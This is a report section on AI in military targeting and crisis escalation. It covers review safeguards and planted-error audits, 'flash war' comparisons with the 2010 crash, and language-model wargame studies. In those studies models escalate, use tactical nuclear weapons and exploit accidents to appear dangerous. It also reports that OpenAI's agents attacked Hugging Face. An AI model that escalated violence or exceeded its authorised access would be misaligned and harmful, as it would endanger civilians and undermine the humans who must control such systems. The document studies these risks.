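### Remedies and what they cost in time

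AI could free up some of the time needed for better review. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle technical details so that people can spend more time on larger questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. But commanders have to protect that time, or their staff will use it to process more targets.

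The best protection against anchoring is probably a second officer who examines the image before seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. If each officer independently catches half of the 250 wrong recommendations, about 63 get past both, compared with 125 that get past one officer alone. Officers who rely on the same outdated database will tend to miss the same errors, so the second officer should have different evidence, such as a new satellite image.

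At five minutes each, second looks at all 5,000 targets would take 52 officers an eight-hour shift. Rechecking only the fifth of targets closest to homes, schools and hospitals would take about ten officers. The two officers reviewing a target can work at the same time, so the strike need not wait much longer. There is little direct evidence for the benefit, though. Kahn and colleagues asked everyone for an answer before showing the advice, so they could not test whether that order helped.

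Showing uncertainty adds less delay, since a confidence score takes a few seconds to read. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people can use such signals, though the public sample mostly ignored the same information. A score can also measure the wrong thing. A computer-vision model might correctly identify a building with 98% confidence, while the record that calls the building a barracks is ten years old. Showing when each target was last checked would often be more useful than adding another percentage.

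Explanations can encourage trust as well as thought, so they need care. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the reluctance to rely on software. That helps when the recommendation is right, but it could be dangerous when a wrong one comes with a convincing explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. The same research supports designs that make people verify the advice themselves, for instance by asking an officer to name one piece of evidence from outside the system.

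Planted errors would show whether reviewers are checking recommendations. A staff could add 50 false recommendations to a day's 5,000, blocked so that none could lead to a strike. Reviewing them at 17 seconds each would add about 14 minutes of work. If reviewers catch 25 of the 50, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 64%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Planted errors also give reviewers practice in finding mistakes, which are rare in a good system.

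Planted errors could damage trust if people mistake them for real failures, as the Australian cadets' loss of trust suggests. Supervisors should warn reviewers that some recommendations are false and reveal which ones soon afterward. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because an obvious error, such as a fishing boat in a desert, would test only whether the reviewer was paying attention.

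Audits don't delay the decision, because another team can do them afterward. If 125 wrong recommendations get through along with all the sound ones, about one in 40 approved targets is wrong. A random sample of 200 would then contain about five errors, and almost certainly at least one. At 30 minutes each, checking the sample takes 100 hours. When the targets are buildings listed days in advance, the team could check the sample before the strikes and prevent mistakes instead of only counting them. The team should also sample rejected recommendations, because an audit of approvals alone would miss algorithm aversion and reward officers who reject everything.

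A commander could guarantee time for all these checks by capping the number of targets each officer approves in an hour. For a launcher that stays in place for an average of one hour, an extra five minutes of checking would lose about 8% of the chances to hit it. For one that stays ten hours, the loss would be less than 1%, and for a building it would usually be nothing. A sensible limit would therefore depend on the target, with an exception for weapons that are about to fire. Watson also argues that armed forces should pair acceleration with control and regulate their own tempo.

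Shereshevsky argues for limits for a different reason, which would apply even if every recommendation were correct. The laws of war allow an army to attack lawful targets but do not require it to attack them all, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find so many. In his example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. He and Yuval Shany have considered a rule that would presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another that would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

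## Escalation when both sides act at machine speed

If only one side uses software, a wrong classification leads to a wrong strike. If both sides do, each side's software also reacts to the other's, so one mistake can start a series of responses that nobody intended. In this invented example, two navies are patrolling the same strait:

1. A Blue drone swerves to avoid a fishing boat, and Red's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack.
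2. Red's software jams the drone's radio link.
3. Blue's rules treat jamming as a sign of attack, so its software switches on a targeting radar.
4. Red's rules assume that a missile follows a targeting radar, so its software fires at the ship carrying it.
5. Blue's software fires back at the launcher.

Nothing malfunctioned, and officers on each side had approved every rule. If the sequence takes a minute, both admirals learn about it after sailors have died. With people making each decision, the sequence might have taken a day, and Blue could have explained the swerve by radio.

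A conflict escalates when each side follows rules that answer force with more force, and speed reduces the time available to correct those rules. Suppose each response is 20% stronger than the one before, so that the 38th is about a thousand times as strong as the original move. Governments would have more than five weeks to stop the process at one response a day, but just over six minutes at one every ten seconds. If each response is instead 10% weaker than the last, the conflict dies out, and faster responses end it sooner.

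### From flash crash to "flash war"

Scharre calls the feared escalation at machine speed a "flash war". In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described competitors having to move faster to keep up with one another. He compares a flash war to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

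American regulators traced the crash partly to a program that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Researchers have since disputed how much the first program contributed to the crash. Regulators added circuit breakers for individual stocks, which at first stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

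War resembles automated trading in some ways, since rivals write their programs in secret, the programs react to one another, and nobody tests them together beforehand. The lack of testing is a worse problem in war, because trading programs interact every working day and their engineers can study the results, while two armies' programs might first interact in a crisis.

The comparison with financial markets does not extend to the remedy. An exchange sees every order, can halt all trading at once and can cancel trades afterward. As Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018), "battlefields lack these fail-safes". If one army pauses, the other can keep firing, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

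Physical forces also move much more slowly than stock orders, and ships take days to cross an ocean. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarizes his view that logistics limit physical war but that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks and between forces already within range of each other. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a larger fear that leaders could start a war but lose the ability to limit or end it. He considers this unlikely in the near or even medium term.

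### RAND's war game with autonomous weapons

In a war game described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players had AI and autonomous systems to use in a crisis, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND's team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain might recognize a ship's slow turn away as a concession, while software might register only that the ship's radar was still on.

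Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A threat to let a machine fire is frightening when its owner gives up the chance to hold back, so leaders might deliberately reduce human control during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most damage.

One exploratory game can show that speed may cause unintended escalation, but not how often it would. RAND recommended more games, including some at the strategic level.

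### Language models in simulated crises

Newer experiments put language models in charge of imaginary countries to test whether the models' choices escalate a crisis. They do not test reaction speed, because the models take turns and the game waits for every player.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

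In the neutral scenario, which had no opening conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario were nuclear, but that averaged 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20. These models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

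*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared AI models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with three newer models. Each side led a nuclear-armed superpower and chose its move without seeing the other's. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

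| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Its reversal in wins could plausibly be luck, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the rise in nuclear use is much harder to attribute to chance. However, the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The deadline also limited the number of turns, but did not reduce the time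 to think about each one.

In Payne's games, a nuclear-level move also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war but reached it twice through such accidents. At a 10% risk per move, a side that makes ten nuclear-level moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident, so a leader who plans to stop just short of all-out nuclear war may reach it anyway.

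#### How the rules affect the results

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear fighting also destroyed both sides' forces, but a side could win with little of its army left. The 95% figure may therefore partly reflect how well the models understood the rules.

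*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some support for this. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they do not claim to know which difference from Payne's games mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Those runs would cost little and should be done before anyone describes language models as naturally warlike.

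AI models often give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. The share of answers in these scenarios that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

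The language of the question can also affect what a model recommends. Jensen's team cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These experiments are more relevant to advice than to automatic fire, because weapons that respond within seconds, such as a ship's close-in defenses, follow much narrower rules than a chatbot does. But staffs already take advice from language models. A deadline or a change of wording may alter that advice, so before a crisis a staff should test the exact model and prompts it will use.

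Establishing how often real leaders would follow such advice requires human players, not simulation alone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment that randomly varied what players with at least ten years of national security experience knew about a rival's use of AI. A similar experiment could randomly vary whether players received AI advice and how much time they had to question it.

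### How AI could calm a crisis

AI could also prevent escalation. In the strait, software that combined radar with video might have detected the fishing boat and ignored the drone's turn. Governments in a crisis often prepare for the worst because they know little. Evidence that the enemy's missiles are still in storage could persuade them to wait. This works only if the evidence is right and leaders believe it, which gives an enemy good reason to fake it.

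Leaders also have strong reasons to keep authority for themselves, since they gain nothing if software starts a war the government does not want. Uncrewed machines can even make restraint easier, because losing one kills nobody. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but had time to call it off, which an automatic response would not have allowed. He said the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

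The strongest military argument for speed is that delay can invite an attack. Suppose a country needs an hour to approve a response and its enemy can destroy its launchers in 40 minutes. The enemy then has a reason to strike first, which an automatic response would remove. Payne's games offer limited support for this worry. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models, which came to predict that it would probably not retaliate. But automatic retaliation turns a false alarm into a war. Forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find, are a safer solution because they let a government wait for better evidence and still respond.

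### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. According to a review of *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and was already on high alert for retaliation.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He doubted it because he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

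A rough calculation with invented figures shows why his doubt mattered. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the system produced a false alarm on one night a year. An alarm would then have about a 3.5% chance of being real. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while nine false alarms in ten would show so few. The chance then falls to about 1 in 2,500. A system that responded to the alarm alone could not have taken the number of missiles into account.

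A missile from the United States took roughly half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, which gave Petrov minutes to think. If the weapons had been close to the border, he might have had almost no time. Software could have applied the same test instantly, but only if its designers had foreseen that a false alarm might show five missiles. Petrov did not control any weapons, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning, but they would have started from a report that an attack was under way and had less time to question it.

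### Human control and circuit breakers

According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover only the final decision, not the software that shapes the choices beforehand or the conventional fighting that could bring a government to that point.

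A circuit breaker could act earlier. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania wants military leaders to learn from how financial regulators responded to the 2010 crash. Rodriguez reports that Scharre also favors circuit breakers and considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

A force can adopt one without waiting for its rivals to agree. For example, its software could keep shooting down incoming missiles but need an officer's permission before firing at an enemy ship or launcher. In the strait, this would have stopped Red at step 4. The force would sometimes lose the chance to destroy a launcher before it fired again, but it could still defend itself while the officer decided.

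Limits on military software are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but an army can change a software setting in seconds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will not choose catastrophic escalation. It concludes that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries used the models tested in escalation simulations.

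States can limit behavior that outsiders can see, so that conclusion goes too far. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not aim guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. Each navy could check this by watching the other. A modern version could keep armed drones at least a fixed distance from the other side's ships, whatever software the drones use.

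### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' statements do not mention limits on automatic military responses. President Xi Jinping said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

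InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no starting date, and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting exchanges on testing models and keeping human judgement "firmly in command". On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

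Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the planned channel to handle accidents in computer networks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested it could be used when an AI agent from one country breaks into websites in the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

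Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but the company says it did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A government cannot warn a rival about an attack until it knows that the attack came from its own country.

Even with good reporting, officials cannot confer as fast as machines act. If it takes ten minutes to get the right people on the line, two systems that each respond every ten seconds will have made 120 moves between them. The channel therefore needs circuit breakers to stop the exchange first, while officials can still prevent escalation.

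The two sides also have to believe each other. In Payne's games, a side that escalated by accident had no way to prove it, and some models used their own accidents to seem more dangerous. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before such a crisis. Officials who have already reported small accidents honestly will be more likely to be believed when they report a large one.
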